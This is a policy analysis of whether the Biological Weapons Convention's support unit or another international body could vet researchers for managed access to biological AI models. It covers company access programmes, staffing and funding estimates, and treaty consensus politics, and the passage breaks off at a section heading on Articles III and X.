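# Could an international organization vet researchers for access to biological AI?

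## What researcher vetting involves and what its host must be able to do

Biological AI means AI models that can give expert help in biology. Some are specialised tools trained on biological data, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of proteins. Others are general models with many skills, including biology, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI and Anthropic, two American developers, now open the full biological abilities of their strongest models only to users who meet stated conditions. Biosecurity specialists call this managed access. Before granting it, a company vets the applicant by checking who she is, where she works and what she wants the model for.

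Each company vets researchers separately, by its own rules. One alternative is a shared credential, which is a checkable record that a named researcher has passed vetting. Several developers could accept the same credential. A host organization would have to run the scheme and answer for its decisions. Three international candidates for host are the small office that serves the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), the treaty that has banned biological weapons since 1975; the World Health Organization (WHO); and a new body that states would set up by treaty.

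### Why developers restrict biological AI

A tool that predicts how deadly an emerging virus is, or how readily it spreads, helps people who design vaccines, but the same predictions could help someone design a worse virus. Carter and Butchello (2026) use this example in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* to explain why a developer might withhold a tool. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit security organization in Washington, published the framework in January 2026. Carter and Butchello also point out that release is hard to undo. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, users can remove the safeguards and share copies, and the developer cannot get them back.

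*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) argues that a developer should at least know whether it trusts the person asking, because letting everyone in and blocking only the dangerous answers doesn't work in biology. Users can get round keyword filters. Comparing a new sequence with those of known pathogens catches copies but misses novel designs, and no current method reliably predicts from a sequence whether the result would cause disease.

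Vetting often determines how much a model will answer, more than which model a person gets. OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, its newest model for biology and drug development, on 30 October 2026. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), it has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra. On OpenAI's own test of knowledge relevant to biological risk, Astra refused 29.2% of the questions and GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4%. The questions were chosen for their riskiness, so these figures are a poor guide to how often either model would refuse in ordinary laboratory work. Anthropic has a similar arrangement. Only vetted organizations can use its Mythos 5.2, while Fable 5.2 is more widely available. Anthropic's product page *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the two as one underlying model, with safeguards that intervene on Fable.

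### The companies' programmes in late 2026

OpenAI opened GPT-Rosalind in April 2026 to business customers in the United States only, and on 11 September extended it to eligible organizations worldwide, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). Access has two tiers, Discovery and Research. Discovery provides an older model, under stricter monitoring, for everyday work such as reviewing literature, analysing data and planning experiments. Research includes the new model and covers what the company regards as frontier biology. An organization approved for Discovery must pass a further review to get Research access.

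Access described as "worldwide" is more limited for university laboratories outside the United States. According to OpenAI's help page *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, a university laboratory without a corporate agreement can apply through an academic plan with free seats, but only if the university is in the United States. A laboratory elsewhere needs an institution with a business or enterprise agreement. OpenAI also offers free access for biodefence work, which the grant directory Kindora lists as available in the countries that OpenAI's ordinary service supports.

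Applicants for GPT-Rosalind go through a government ID check and supply basic information about their business. OpenAI's *Request access*, the application form from the model's preview period, lists what else the company weighs: research with a clear public benefit, procedures for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by insiders, a named person responsible for safety, and tight limits on who can log in. Government bodies have a separate route, which Infobae describes as limited to approved uses in biosecurity, health preparedness and biodefence. OpenAI has a parallel scheme for its mainline models. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires customers to have a purpose that fits their institution's mission and to report any suspected misuse within 24 hours.

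OpenAI reviews the organization, and an owner or administrator there then adds individual users. The employer may be the only one that has looked closely at a given user. A credential for named researchers would therefore require more checking of individuals than OpenAI's published procedure describes.

Anthropic has published less about how it vets researchers. Life scientists apply for Mythos 5.2 through its Life Sciences Verification Program, but the product page lists neither criteria nor eligible countries. The company keeps users' data for 30 days by default to monitor for misuse. In an earlier announcement of 10,000 free or discounted seats for scientists, Anthropic said that it was building the programme with the US government and that its Fable models would keep blocking professional biology queries. The available evidence on nationality is older and concerns research credits. In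 2025, the company excluded applicants for these credits from countries including China, Russia and Iran, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches "AI for Science" grant program*.

According to Carter and Butchello, Google DeepMind lets anyone use a version of AlphaFold 3 through an application programming interface (API), which allows people to send requests to a model without having a copy of it. Users who can show an academic or other noncommercial affiliation may download the weights. Such an affiliation is easy to check but reveals little about what someone intends.

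### Four risk levels and one applicant

Carter and Butchello base the amount of checking on how much a tool could contribute to harm and whether users download it or access it through an API. Their framework is legally non-binding guidance for developers, and it covers specialised biological tools rather than general models.

| Risk level | Example | Check before download | Check before API use |
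|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Model that scores whether a protein will interact with other molecules | None | None |
| 2, low | General model of protein or DNA sequences, with no laboratory validation | Identity and affiliation | None |
| 3, medium | Model that designs variants of one gene-therapy virus to evade immunity | Identity, affiliation and a reason to use the tool | Identity and affiliation |
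| 4, high | Model of high-risk pathogen genomes, validated with new experiments | Identity, affiliation and a specific project that needs the tool | Identity, affiliation and a reason to use the tool |

A virologist at a small university in Paraguay, for example, might want to design a vaccine against a hantavirus, one of a family of viruses that rodents carry. She can download a level 1 tool without giving her name. For a level 2 download, an automated system checks her email address or phone number, and someone confirms that she belongs to an institution with a legitimate interest. A university email address may be enough to confirm this. If the developer has never heard of the university, it looks for the university's website.

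At level 3 the developer checks her identity more thoroughly, by calling her or checking her government identification. It looks for signs that she takes part in science, such as publications, conference appearances or a record in ORCID, the public register of researchers. It may also ask whether she has completed training on misuse, where such training exists. At level 4 it also checks her project by reviewing grant documents and evidence that the university supports or oversees the work, and by talking to a colleague who knows the plans. If she downloads a model at either level, the licence should forbid her to share it.

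Companies that make DNA to order already ask for more information when a customer wants a sequence that resembles a pathogen's, often including a signature from the institution's biosafety officer. The virologist may struggle to provide enough evidence, since she may have three papers, no grant in her own name and no colleague within 500 kilometres who understands the project. Carter and Butchello concede that measures of legitimacy often favour established, well-funded institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. Several of the experts they interviewed wanted flexible criteria, and one wanted a person to weigh the evidence. That seems right, but an official must decide on each exception and be able to defend it, and Carter and Butchello expect that developers would need extra resources to handle levels 3 and 4 at all.

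A developer can require less of applicants for API access, as the table's API column shows, because the model stays on the developer's own computers, where it can monitor how people use the model. An outside host would see none of that activity unless developers reported it.

### Letting universities vouch

Feldman and colleagues would move most of the work to the applicant's employer. They borrow from banking, where "know your customer" rules require banks to identify their clients and monitor their transactions. The virologist would apply through her university, which would confirm her identity and role and vouch for her purpose. The AI company would keep a list of universities it trusts to do this, with stricter entry conditions for riskier models. It would then screen the model's outputs and watch for behaviour that does not fit the declared research. A vaccine developer who generated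 influenza-like sequences would pass review, but someone who had declared an interest in mitochondria would have to explain why they needed them. A person, never an automated system, would decide whether to suspend access.

The scheme costs little to run because universities already know their staff. Researchers without a post can ask an institution to sponsor them. Universities also have a reason to be careful, since one that repeatedly vouched for bad users could lose access for everyone it vouches for. Companies would share lists of excluded users so that someone banned by one company could not sign up with another.

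The weak point is the reliability of a university's assurance. A large American university has a biosafety committee and a compliance office. The virologist's university may have neither, and the AI company would then have to decide whether to trust an unknown institution instead of an unknown researcher. A genuine affiliation can also be the reason for concern. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) describes several cases, including a user at a military research institute whom Anthropic blocked. The government exclusion lists that Feldman and colleagues name are all American: the Treasury's list of sanctioned persons, the State Department's list of terrorist organizations and the Commerce Department's Entity List.

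### The tasks, in order

Whoever does the vetting, the work breaks down into much the same steps.

1. Set the criteria. Someone decides which models call for vetting and what evidence is enough at each level. Both answers will change as models improve.
2. Confirm identity and affiliation. The applicant is a real person, the university exists, and she works there.
3. Check background and purpose. This runs from reading her publications to searching exclusion lists and, in a stricter scheme, criminal or security records. The project has to make sense for someone in her position.
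4. Decide. Most files will be easy. The rest need an official with enough biology to tell an unusual project from a suspicious one.
5. Issue the credential. Developers must be able to confirm that it is genuine, that the person logging in is its owner, and which models, purposes and dates it covers.
6. Renew or revoke it. People change jobs and projects. Evidence of misuse will usually turn up first at the developer, which sees the queries, so the host needs a channel for receiving it and a way to tell the other developers.
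7. Hear appeals. Someone who did not take the original decision looks at it again.

One organization need not perform all seven steps. Feldman and colleagues assign the second and much of the third to universities and leave the fourth to the companies. A proposal for an international host should state which steps the host would perform, because an organization could be well suited to the first but incapable of the third.

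### Tests for a host

Most international organizations are based on a treaty, a written agreement that binds the countries that join it, called States Parties. A permanent staff, the secretariat, carries out the work. Members fund it through assessed contributions, which are mandatory shares of the budget, and often through voluntary gifts as well. Members make many decisions by consensus, meaning a proposal passes only if no participating state objects.

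The host needs a legal mandate to vet researchers and an assurance that AI companies will honour its credential. A company can vet researchers under contract because they accept its terms in order to use the service. An international secretariat may do only what its treaty or its members authorise, so states would have to agree that it can collect personal data and pass judgement on private individuals. That agreement would still not bind OpenAI or Anthropic, which could ignore the credential unless they promised to honour it or a government required them to.

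The host also needs staff and money, and how much depends on how many researchers apply and how deeply it checks each one. Software does most of a level 2 check. A level 4 check involves reading grant documents and phoning a colleague, perhaps in Spanish or Chinese, and must be repeated whenever the project changes. Assessed contributions suit this better than gifts, because if a donor lost interest and the scheme stopped, researchers would hold credentials that no one maintains.

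The host must be able to update its criteria quickly and revoke credentials even faster. Within seven months of launching GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI had expanded access worldwide, created tiers and put a new model in the top one. If the host could change its criteria only at a yearly meeting of governments, they would often be out of date. Revocation is more urgent because it responds to suspected misuse, which OpenAI requires customers to report within 24 hours. If the host took a month to act on such a report, the user could keep using models from every other developer that accepts the credential.

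Access to information about people is probably the hardest of the tests. Anyone can look up a researcher's publications, and a university can confirm employment. But criminal records, security files and passport databases belong to national governments, which share them reluctantly or not at all. Even a company with great technical skill can be unable to verify nationality. ERP Today's *Anthropic’s Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules* reports that on 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department directed Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, and that Anthropic cut off every user because it could not reliably verify nationality in real time.

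The same episode shows why a host should be independent of any one state. Two weeks after the block, according to the German broadcaster DW, the US government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to some American organizations that run or defend critical infrastructure. The government's concern was software vulnerabilities rather than biology, but a hospital in Nairobi or Lyon that depended on the model would have had the same reason to want an independent host. Independence requires funding from more than one government, and it requires that no single government can choose the criteria, supply all the background information or direct a decision about a particular person.

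Applicants have to trust the host with confidential material. A level 4 file could hold a passport scan, a colleague's name and an unpublished research plan, which drug companies guard closely. Together, the files would also show who works on dangerous pathogens and what each person is trying to do, which an intelligence service would want to know. The host therefore has to keep the files from its own member states, even though those states own the organization.

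Finally, researchers need a way to challenge the host's refusals. On its help page, OpenAI tells rejected applicants to follow the instructions in the decision notice and describes no appeal. The terms for its mainline models let it suspend access "in its sole discretion". While companies vet separately, a researcher whom one company rejects can try another. With a shared credential, a mistake by the host could shut her out of every participating model at once. She probably couldn't sue the host either, since international organizations generally have immunity from suit in national courts. The host would therefore have to give her reasons for its decision and provide its own independent review.

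### The case for an international host

Neither of the two proposals above assigns vetting to an international organization. Carter and Butchello address their recommendations to funders, developers and the platforms that offer models to users. Feldman and colleagues rely on universities and the companies, partly because that requires no new law. Making the BWC's support office, the WHO or a new treaty body the host would add to these designs, and that addition needs its own justification.

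The most practical argument for an international organization is coverage. With members in nearly every region, it could give a virologist in Paraguay the same route to access as a colleague in Boston, and small developers that cannot afford to vet anyone could rely on the result. This assumes that a credential leads to access, but a company may decline to serve a country for commercial reasons, or the government with authority over the company may forbid it to. A credential also has no effect on access to models whose weights are already free to download.

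Neutrality is a strong argument for an international host, because vetting is now done by American companies using American exclusion lists and, in Anthropic's case, through a programme built with the American government. An international secretariat could apply one published standard to everyone. But if member states write that standard by consensus, each can hold out for terms that suit its own scientists or exclude a rival's. If the secretariat writes it, states have to accept being overruled about their own nationals. Neutral staff also do not help much if the background information on each applicant comes from the government with the greatest interest in the decision.

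The last argument concerns states that distrust American firms. Their scientists may be unwilling to give passports and research plans to a company in San Francisco, and their governments may forbid it. An organization in which those governments have a vote might get the cooperation that a company cannot. This is plausible, and the June order gave foreign governments a new reason to want a different gatekeeper. But the whole case depends on this prediction, and a government that dislikes American control could still refuse to tell an office in Geneva which of its virologists has a security file. The US government would also have to be willing to let an organization it does not control help decide who may use models that it has already shown it is prepared to switch off.

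## The Biological Weapons Convention's support unit: mandate, staff and caseload

The BWC's Implementation Support Unit (ISU) in Geneva has four posts, one of which expires in 2027 unless governments extend it. Vetting 20,000 researchers a year would take about 18 people, on fairly modest assumptions. States Parties would have to make the ISU much larger and change the kind of work it does before it could host the vetting.

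### What the ISU does now

States Parties created the Implementation Support Unit (ISU) in 2006, at one of the Review Conferences they hold every five years to take stock of the treaty. They asked it to provide administrative support for their meetings, help countries join and carry out the treaty, and handle the declarations that members exchange each year. Later Review Conferences renewed the mandate and added a database where countries request or offer assistance. None of these tasks involves judging an individual scientist. The history of the mandate comes from the ISU's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological...* (2025), a background paper for a UN conference on the Middle East.

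In 2026, States Parties have a three-day annual meeting and three week-long sessions of the Working Group they set up in 2022 to recommend ways of strengthening the treaty. Richard Guthrie's daily reports, CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), record six new versions of the chair's draft between 17 and 27 August. ISU staff sent some of them out overnight.

In the annual declarations, known as confidence-building measures, governments describe their high-security laboratories and biodefence programmes, unusual outbreaks of disease, relevant laws, past weapons programmes and vaccine factories. The most submitted in one year is 113, out of 189 States Parties, and the ISU had received 108 for the latest round by 12 September 2025. It collects them through an electronic platform, but the treaty has no formal system for verifying what governments write. The ISU therefore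 has experience receiving about a hundred sensitive files a year from states, but little experience deciding whether they are true.

ISU staff also manage projects that donors pay for. One is a four-year programme in Africa, which has included workshops in Mauritania, Tunisia and Comoros on drafting laws and preparing declarations. The European Union (EU) pays for a fellowship for young scientists from the global South, which is probably as close as the ISU gets to individual researchers. Governments are supposed to name a national contact point for the treaty, and a vetting scheme could ask these officials to confirm that an unfamiliar university exists.

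### Four posts and a borrowed one

The ISU started with three posts and gained a fourth in 2022. The chair notes in the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) that States Parties created the fourth post only for 2023 to 2027. But the BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) lists five ISU officers and an intern. The officers are a chief, three political affairs officers and an associate political affairs officer. The report doesn't explain the fifth officer, who may be paid with project money. The officers may well have scientific training, but their job is to support diplomacy.

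In October 2025 the chair proposed making the fourth post permanent and adding three more, for a total of seven. These posts would support two new mechanisms, one for reviewing science and technology and one for international cooperation, along with extra databases and training. None of the three new staff would be free to vet researchers. In February 2026 delegations agreed to the paragraph on enlarging the ISU, but CBW Events reported that they left the staff numbers blank because those depend on the rest of the package. The agreement is provisional, since governments can withdraw their agreement to any paragraph until they adopt the whole report.

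### Who pays

The BWC receives no money from the UN's regular budget, according to *Financial Matters*, a page from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, which houses the ISU. States Parties pay the convention's costs through assessed contributions. Their shares follow the UN's own budget scale, adjusted for differences in membership.

UNODA's online dashboard shows what each country owes, and UNODA keeps further information in an area open only to participating governments. UNODA's *Latest Information* (2025) also lists monthly summaries of contributions. The chair of the December 2025 annual meeting pointed delegates to a separate report on the treaty's overall finances. Anyone costing a proposal can get the current budget and arrears from these sources. Members owed the BWC almost $190,000 in March 2017, according to The Trench's *Pay up in the name of BW disarmament (2)*, but that figure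 is too old to use in a budget today.

Late payment can stop work. Arms Control Law's *Pay up in the name of BW disarmament* (2017) describes UN rules that barred the secretariat from convening a meeting or renewing a staff contract until it had the cash and members had paid their arrears. The ISU had two people at the time, and they spent part of their working time chasing governments for money.

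States Parties responded in 2018 by creating a Working Capital Fund, a reserve that covers short-term gaps and is financed by voluntary contributions. Reaching Critical Will's *2018 Biological Weapons Convention Meeting of States Parties* (2018) argued that the fund gave some relief but did not solve the underlying problem, that a few states did not pay in full and on time. Finances had improved by 2023, partly because of the fund and partly because more members paid, according to the BioWeapons Prevention Project (BWPP). The chair's 2025 draft would go further, with a five-year budget, a 5% contingency and a reserve large enough to cover a full year. It would also allow a payment plan for any state that has fallen three years behind.

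These measures would also help a vetting scheme, which would need them more than the ISU does now. Governments can postpone a conference if money runs short, but a vetting scheme would have to keep running so that it could revoke credentials without delay.

Governments are supposed to deal with the budget at their annual meeting. In December 2025 they set the dates for 2026 but could not agree on a programme of work or rules of procedure, and the three-day meeting closed on its first day. According to CBW Events, they had not properly discussed the budget or the ISU's annual report at these meetings since 2022. A host for vetting would handle passports and research plans, so its members would need to read its accounts and ask about its mistakes. The ISU currently has no reliable meeting where they could do this.

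### A caseload estimate

No one has run an international vetting scheme for biological AI, so its workload can only be estimated from assumptions. The estimate below assumes that 20,000 researchers apply each year. It also assumes that most applications are routine and need something like the level 2 check in Carter and Butchello's framework, some need further checks, as at level 3, and a few are as difficult as those at level 4. Every number in the first three columns is an assumption.

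| Type of application | Share | Hours each | Applications | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 80% | 0.5 | 16,000 | 8,000 |
| Needs further checks | 15% | 3 | 3,000 | 9,000 |
| Difficult | 5% | 12 | 1,000 | 12,000 |
| All | 100% | 1.45 on average | 20,000 | 29,000 |

Also assuming that a full-time employee works 1,600 hours a year, the scheme needs about 18 people. The four people in the ISU's established posts could together supply 6,400 hours, enough for about 4,400 applications if they did no other work.

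The number of applicants is the least certain input, so it is worth varying it tenfold in each direction.

| Applications a year | Hours | Full-time staff | Compared with the ISU's four posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 2,900 | 1.8 | Just under half |
| 20,000 | 29,000 | 18 | 4.5 times |
| 200,000 | 290,000 | 181 | 45 times |

Vetting by the Implementation Support Unit (ISU) looks feasible at 2,000 applications a year. Two extra people could do the work, and a pilot for one or two developers' most dangerous models might never exceed that volume. At 200,000 applications a year, the ISU would need a vetting staff much larger than its existing diplomatic office.

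The share of difficult files affects staffing almost as much as the number of applications does. Difficult files make up 5% of applications but take 41% of the hours. If their share rose to 10% and that of routine files fell to 75%, the scheme would need 25 people. Even if software handled every routine file with no human time, the remaining 4,000 applications would still occupy 13 people.

These estimates leave out appeals. If the host refused one applicant in twenty, half of them appealed and each appeal took six hours, that would add 3,000 hours, or about two more people. Urgent revocation would take more staff time. Keeping one person on duty at all hours takes 8,760 hours a year, or five and a half full-time jobs, which is more than the ISU's entire staff. An on-call rota would take fewer staff hours, provided that the person on call had the authority to revoke a credential. The host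 would also need security specialists and software engineers.

OpenAI's free programme for academics offers a rough check on the volume. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* promises access for 100,000 researchers at selected institutions. According to the University of Oklahoma's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026), a letter to its staff, the company had more than 13,000 first-wave applications to review by 10 August 2026. Each successful applicant can invite four students or collaborators, so these applications represented up to 65,000 people.

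Applicants signed in with a university email address, confirmed their affiliation through a commercial service, supplied a recent preprint with their name on it and briefly described their research. They did not go through biosecurity vetting. The programme also covers mathematics and engineering, and free software attracts people who would never need a restricted biology model. A biology credential would draw applicants from fewer subjects, but from more countries and from companies as well as universities. By comparison, 20,000 a year seems a reasonable middle estimate and 200,000 seems rather high, at least at first.

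The number of staff needed also depends heavily on whom the host checks. On the assumptions above, checking 13,000 lead researchers would take 12 people. If every member of their groups needed a personal credential, the 65,000 checks would take 59 people. OpenAI handled its own surge in demand by opening a waiting list and allocating the first 10,000 seats by lottery. A lottery is a fair way to hand out free subscriptions, but a virologist whose vaccine project depended on access would have good reason to object.

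### What the ISU would need, in order

The ISU would need a new mandate to vet private individuals, and States Parties would have to agree to it by consensus. The next Review Conference is due in 2027 and the one after that in 2032, so a proposal that misses the first could wait years. States Parties could avoid that wait by calling a special conference. A Review Conference can also leave a decision to an annual meeting, as the 2016 conference did when it failed to agree on a work programme. The 2017 meeting then agreed on one.

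The mandate would have to specify how far the ISU may judge people. In August 2026, delegations found this awkward even for a handful of scientific advisers whom governments would nominate. They discussed what should happen if an adviser failed to declare a conflict of interest, and whether the nominating state would share the blame, but reached no answer. Vetting would raise similar questions about thousands of people whom no government had nominated.

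States Parties would then have to create posts for biologists and for people who speak the applicants' languages. A scheme with 18 reviewers would also need managers. The ISU's current staff could help with recruitment, but they have never vetted applicants and so could not train reviewers to do it.

Funding rules should be settled next, before anyone starts work, because contracts last only as long as the money does. Guthrie's *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026) describes a proposal to merge several of the ISU's databases into one portal, with voluntary contributions paying to build it and assessed contributions paying to run it. The same division could suit vetting. Donors like to pay for new projects, but a system that holds people's credentials needs money long after it is built.

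The ISU's databases would be a poor model for vetting software. They hold information that governments choose to submit, largely so that other governments can see it, but the ISU would have to withhold vetting files from those same governments. Before accepting its first application, it would need to build separate storage, a log of who had opened each file, and a secure way for developers to check credentials and report misuse.

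The legal arrangements would probably take as long as the software. The ISU sits inside the UN's disarmament office, so agreements with AI companies and identity-checking firms would most likely need the UN's approval and perhaps its signature. UN lawyers would have to settle who is responsible if the ISU leaks a file or approves someone who then misuses a model, and set up an appeals process independent of the ISU. OpenAI and Anthropic would still have to agree to honour the credentials. Even if the 2027 conference approved the whole plan, which is unlikely, issuing a first credential before 2029 would be fast.

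### Whether donors could fill the gap

The ISU already relies on voluntary contributions for much of its work outside meetings. UNODA names 18 governments that have helped with money, training materials or events, along with the EU and the Global Partnership, a group of countries that funds work against weapons of mass destruction. The EU has given more than €14 million since 2006. In August 2026, Canada, France, Kazakhstan, the Philippines, the United Kingdom and the EU paid for 33 experts from developing countries to attend the Working Group.

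Funding would have to grow considerably. If each post costs €200,000 a year with overheads, which is another assumption, eighteen reviewers would cost €3.6 million a year, about five times the EU's average annual support over two decades. Appeals and round-the-clock cover would bring the total to about €5 million, excluding software. Several governments could easily afford this, and so could the AI companies, which would save money if someone else did their vetting.

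Accepting it would be harder, as delegations found in August when they discussed a trust fund for the new cooperation mechanism. The draft contained bracketed text, not yet agreed, that would let the fund take money from sources other than States Parties. The EU is one such source, although all its member countries belong to the BWC. On the first day, the Netherlands argued that the fund needed such donors and warned that it was unlikely to contribute if the EU could not. India recalled that the original plan had been to use assessed contributions. Negotiators had switched to voluntary ones to seek consensus, and India wanted to balance the need for donors with caution about where the money came from.

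The next day the United States objected to removing the brackets. Everyone else who spoke favoured a wider pool of donors. Guthrie wrote that the US had not made its concerns clear and appeared to have changed its policy. India suggested a compromise on a related point, under which outside donors could sit on the mechanism's large advisory group but not on the small group that steers it. Canada and South Africa then led private talks, which produced a proposal to split the disputed paragraph in two, but that did not win consensus either. The session ended on 21 August without settling the question, and the negotiators planned to keep talking until the final session in December.

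The dispute concerned one fund that does not yet exist, and the EU's current grants to UNODA continue. But a government that will not let the EU pay for laboratory training may also not let OpenAI pay for decisions about who can use OpenAI's models. Whatever the American reason for caution, another is that a company with customers waiting can press for quick approvals if it funds the body that vets them. The ISU could reduce this risk by charging every participating developer a fixed fee under rules that States Parties approve, so that no company could punish an unwelcome decision by withholding money. The fees would still count as money from outside the membership, so the dispute would have to be settled first.

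Donor governments create a different problem, because their grants usually pay for a named project and then end. The EU's two current decisions cover 2024 to 2026 and 2025 to 2028, and the African programme ends in 2026. A reviewer on a two-year contract may leave just as she has learned the job. Voluntary money could therefore pay for a pilot and for software, but it is a weak basis for the permanent staff.

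### Early signs of failure

A backlog would be the most visible sign, but the average waiting time could hide it. Suppose the ISU grew to seven people, all working only on vetting, and received 20,000 applications. They could clear the 16,000 routine files in 8,000 hours, leaving 3,200 hours for the other 4,000 files, which would need 21,000 hours. The ISU could report that it had processed at least 80% of applications while the difficult ones piled up. Applicants from little-known universities would probably wait longest, because their evidence takes the most work to check. States Parties should ask for waiting times by country and the age of the oldest unresolved files, as well as the average waiting time.

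Automatic approvals would be harder to spot because they make the backlog disappear. If the same seven people spent half an hour on every application, however difficult, they would finish all 20,000 with 1,200 hours to spare. A supervisor could detect this by checking what share of applications get a full review and how long those reviews take. If the share fell from 20% to 5% while the mix of applicants stayed the same, reviewers would be approving people without proper checks. The host could also submit invented applications with false affiliations or incoherent projects and count how many passed.

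Dependence on one donor would be visible in the staff list before it was visible in any decision. If one government or company funded more than about half of the reviewers, its withdrawal could close the scheme within a contract cycle, and everyone in the office would know it. It would be a worse sign if the vetting criteria changed soon after a grant negotiation, or if the office repeatedly approved the donor's own researchers or customers and reviewers could not explain the approvals from the files.

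## Consensus decisions and disputes over technology transfer

States Parties would have to approve the scheme before the ISU could hire reviewers, and any one of the 189 could block approval. They would also have to reconcile vetting with the treaty's promise to share biology for peaceful purposes as fully as possible. Governments have argued about that promise for decades, and refusing credentials to researchers would add to the dispute.

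### How one objection stops a proposal

Under consensus, a state that dislikes a proposal can keep quiet and let it through, but a single objection stops it. The BWC Working Group's 2022 mandate, reproduced in the group's draft report, requires consensus for both its daily work and its final report. The final report then goes to the Review Conference, which by long practice also decides by consensus, so a proposal that the Working Group accepts can still fail there.

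The group's chair, Ambassador Frederico Meyer of Brazil, tracks agreement by colour. Text turns yellow when delegates accept it in informal talks and green when they accept it in a formal meeting. Green text is still provisional. In an automatic transcript from the United Nations (2026), Meyer tells delegates on 20 August that silence means agreement and that he has no doubt they will reopen green text in December.

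A state can also block one paragraph to get its way on another. On 18 August, according to a second United Nations transcript, Russia refused to turn several paragraphs on scientific advice green until a paragraph in a different annex went green too. It did not object to their content, and one of them only let the Review Conference name up to ten reserve experts. Talks on vetting would be open to the same tactic. A government might accept that a model of pathogen genomes needs strict checks but still block the list of restricted models to win a concession on sanctions.

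Consensus could help a vetting scheme, because if the United States, China and Iran had all accepted the criteria, none of them could easily denounce them later. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, can decide by majority, but an outvoted state may cooperate grudgingly or not at all. CBW Events reported that in February 2026 some delegations defended consensus as the basis of multilateral work, while others complained that it gives each state a veto. Both are right, but the veto would probably matter more for vetting because the criteria need frequent changes.

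### The Working Group from 2022 to August 2026

States Parties created the Working Group 21 years after the collapse of talks on a legally binding protocol to strengthen the treaty. They assigned it seven topics, ranging from verification to finance, gave it 15 working days a year for four years, and urged it to finish by the end of 2025. The group missed that date. According to CBW Events, delegates had just reached page 21 of the chair's 29-page draft when the December 2025 session closed.

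Green and yellow text grew from roughly 60% of the draft at the start of the February 2026 session to 75% at its end and 93.5% by the end of the August session. These percentages overstate the progress, because much of any such document is uncontroversial and one disputed phrase can hold up the rest. Meyer said in February that the remaining text might be the hardest.

He opened the August session by citing reports that AI had designed viruses not previously seen in nature, and warned that governance could fall behind. The delegates then spent most of the week on older disputes. CBW Events reported that by 21 August they had agreed on a section on the annual declarations, almost all of a list of topics for future talks on verification, and a yearly schedule for scientific reports. They had not agreed on how far consensus should govern the new bodies, or whether the annual Meeting of States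 Parties may take decisions between Review Conferences. Meyer had set both questions aside on the first day so that other work could continue. They also still disagreed about where the money for the new cooperation fund would come from.

Russia and Iran were the two delegations that had objected in recent sessions. Their ministers met a week before the August session and promised closer cooperation in several forums, including the BWC. The United States also blocked text when it alone refused to join a consensus on regional and gender balance among scientific advisers. Alliances shifted from one paragraph to the next. Russia and the United States wanted the same change to a sentence on national transfer rules, and Iran and the United States both asked for more time on the annual declarations.

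The positions in the table below come from CBW Events and the United Nations transcripts. The last column is a guess at how each delegation would apply its position to vetting.

| Delegation | Position in August 2026 | Likely demand on vetting |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | A government's nomination is the best guarantee of an expert's good faith | Governments vouch for their own scientists |
| Iran | The cooperation mechanism must report on how cooperation is going, including obstacles | A forum in which to contest refusals |
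| China | National transfer rules must respect Article X in particular | Criteria that refer to Article X |
| India | Any verification must treat all states equally; experts declare interests voluntarily | The same criteria for every country |
| United States | National transfer controls help prevent proliferation | No limit on its own export controls |
| Germany and France | Advisers should declare conflicts of interest | Independent reviewers |

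The Working Group's last session is due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention*, so as of early December it has no final report. The Meeting of States Parties follows from 14 to 16 December and should set the dates of the 2027 Review Conference.

Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 Review Conference, told delegates at the closing meeting in August that failure would put them back where they stood in 2021, according to the United Nations transcript. CBW Events reported that some delegates were already wondering about a different forum. In its view, many governments would not pay for another four years of talks. If the December session failed, anyone proposing vetting in 2027 would have neither of the new mechanisms to build on. Even if it succeeded, some decisions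 could wait until 2032, according to Meyer, who warned that the group may need to draft them so that the 2027 conference can carry them out at once.

### Whether the planned mechanisms could vet researchers

The first planned mechanism would advise States Parties on science. Under the chair's October 2025 draft, which delegations have since revised many times, every state could nominate one expert to a Review Group that would meet for four days a year. A smaller Reporting Committee of up to 25 independent experts, meeting for six days a year, would then write findings and recommendations. Temporary groups of up to 15 people could study narrow questions.

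The draft describes the mechanism's functions as advisory and consultative, and bars it from deciding policy, so it could not lawfully approve or refuse the virologist in Paraguay. Its tasks do include reporting on risky technologies and on how governments and others manage them, so it could advise on the criteria, for example by explaining which kinds of model give dangerous help and which only look alarming.

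This advice would arrive slowly. Russia, Iran and Cuba wanted the findings to go to the five-yearly Review Conference. The United Kingdom objected that saving up five annual reports would seriously undermine their value. The compromise gives States Parties an annual report and the Review Conference a five-year compilation. That is better, but OpenAI reorganised its whole biology programme in less time than one of these reports would take. A temporary group could work faster, but the draft would create it by a silence procedure, under which a written proposal passes unless a state objects. One state could therefore block a group on AI.

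The second mechanism would pay for international cooperation. Governments would submit projects, a Steering Group of 20 states would choose among them, and all States Parties would approve the selection as a single package. Money and training would go to governments or through them, so the virologist could not apply herself, but her government could ask for help setting up a biosafety committee at her university. The committee could then vouch for her project when a developer or host asked for evidence of oversight. Helping to set up such committees is probably the most useful thing either mechanism could do for vetting, and it seems to need no change to the draft.

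States Parties could give either body the power to vet researchers. A Review Conference can write new terms of reference, and under the draft, only that conference can change the Steering Group's terms. But the change would need consensus, and it would turn a panel of advisers or a grants committee into an office that judges private individuals. If either body issued credentials without such a decision, a government whose scientist it refused could fairly object that the body had no authority to vet anyone.

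### Articles III and X

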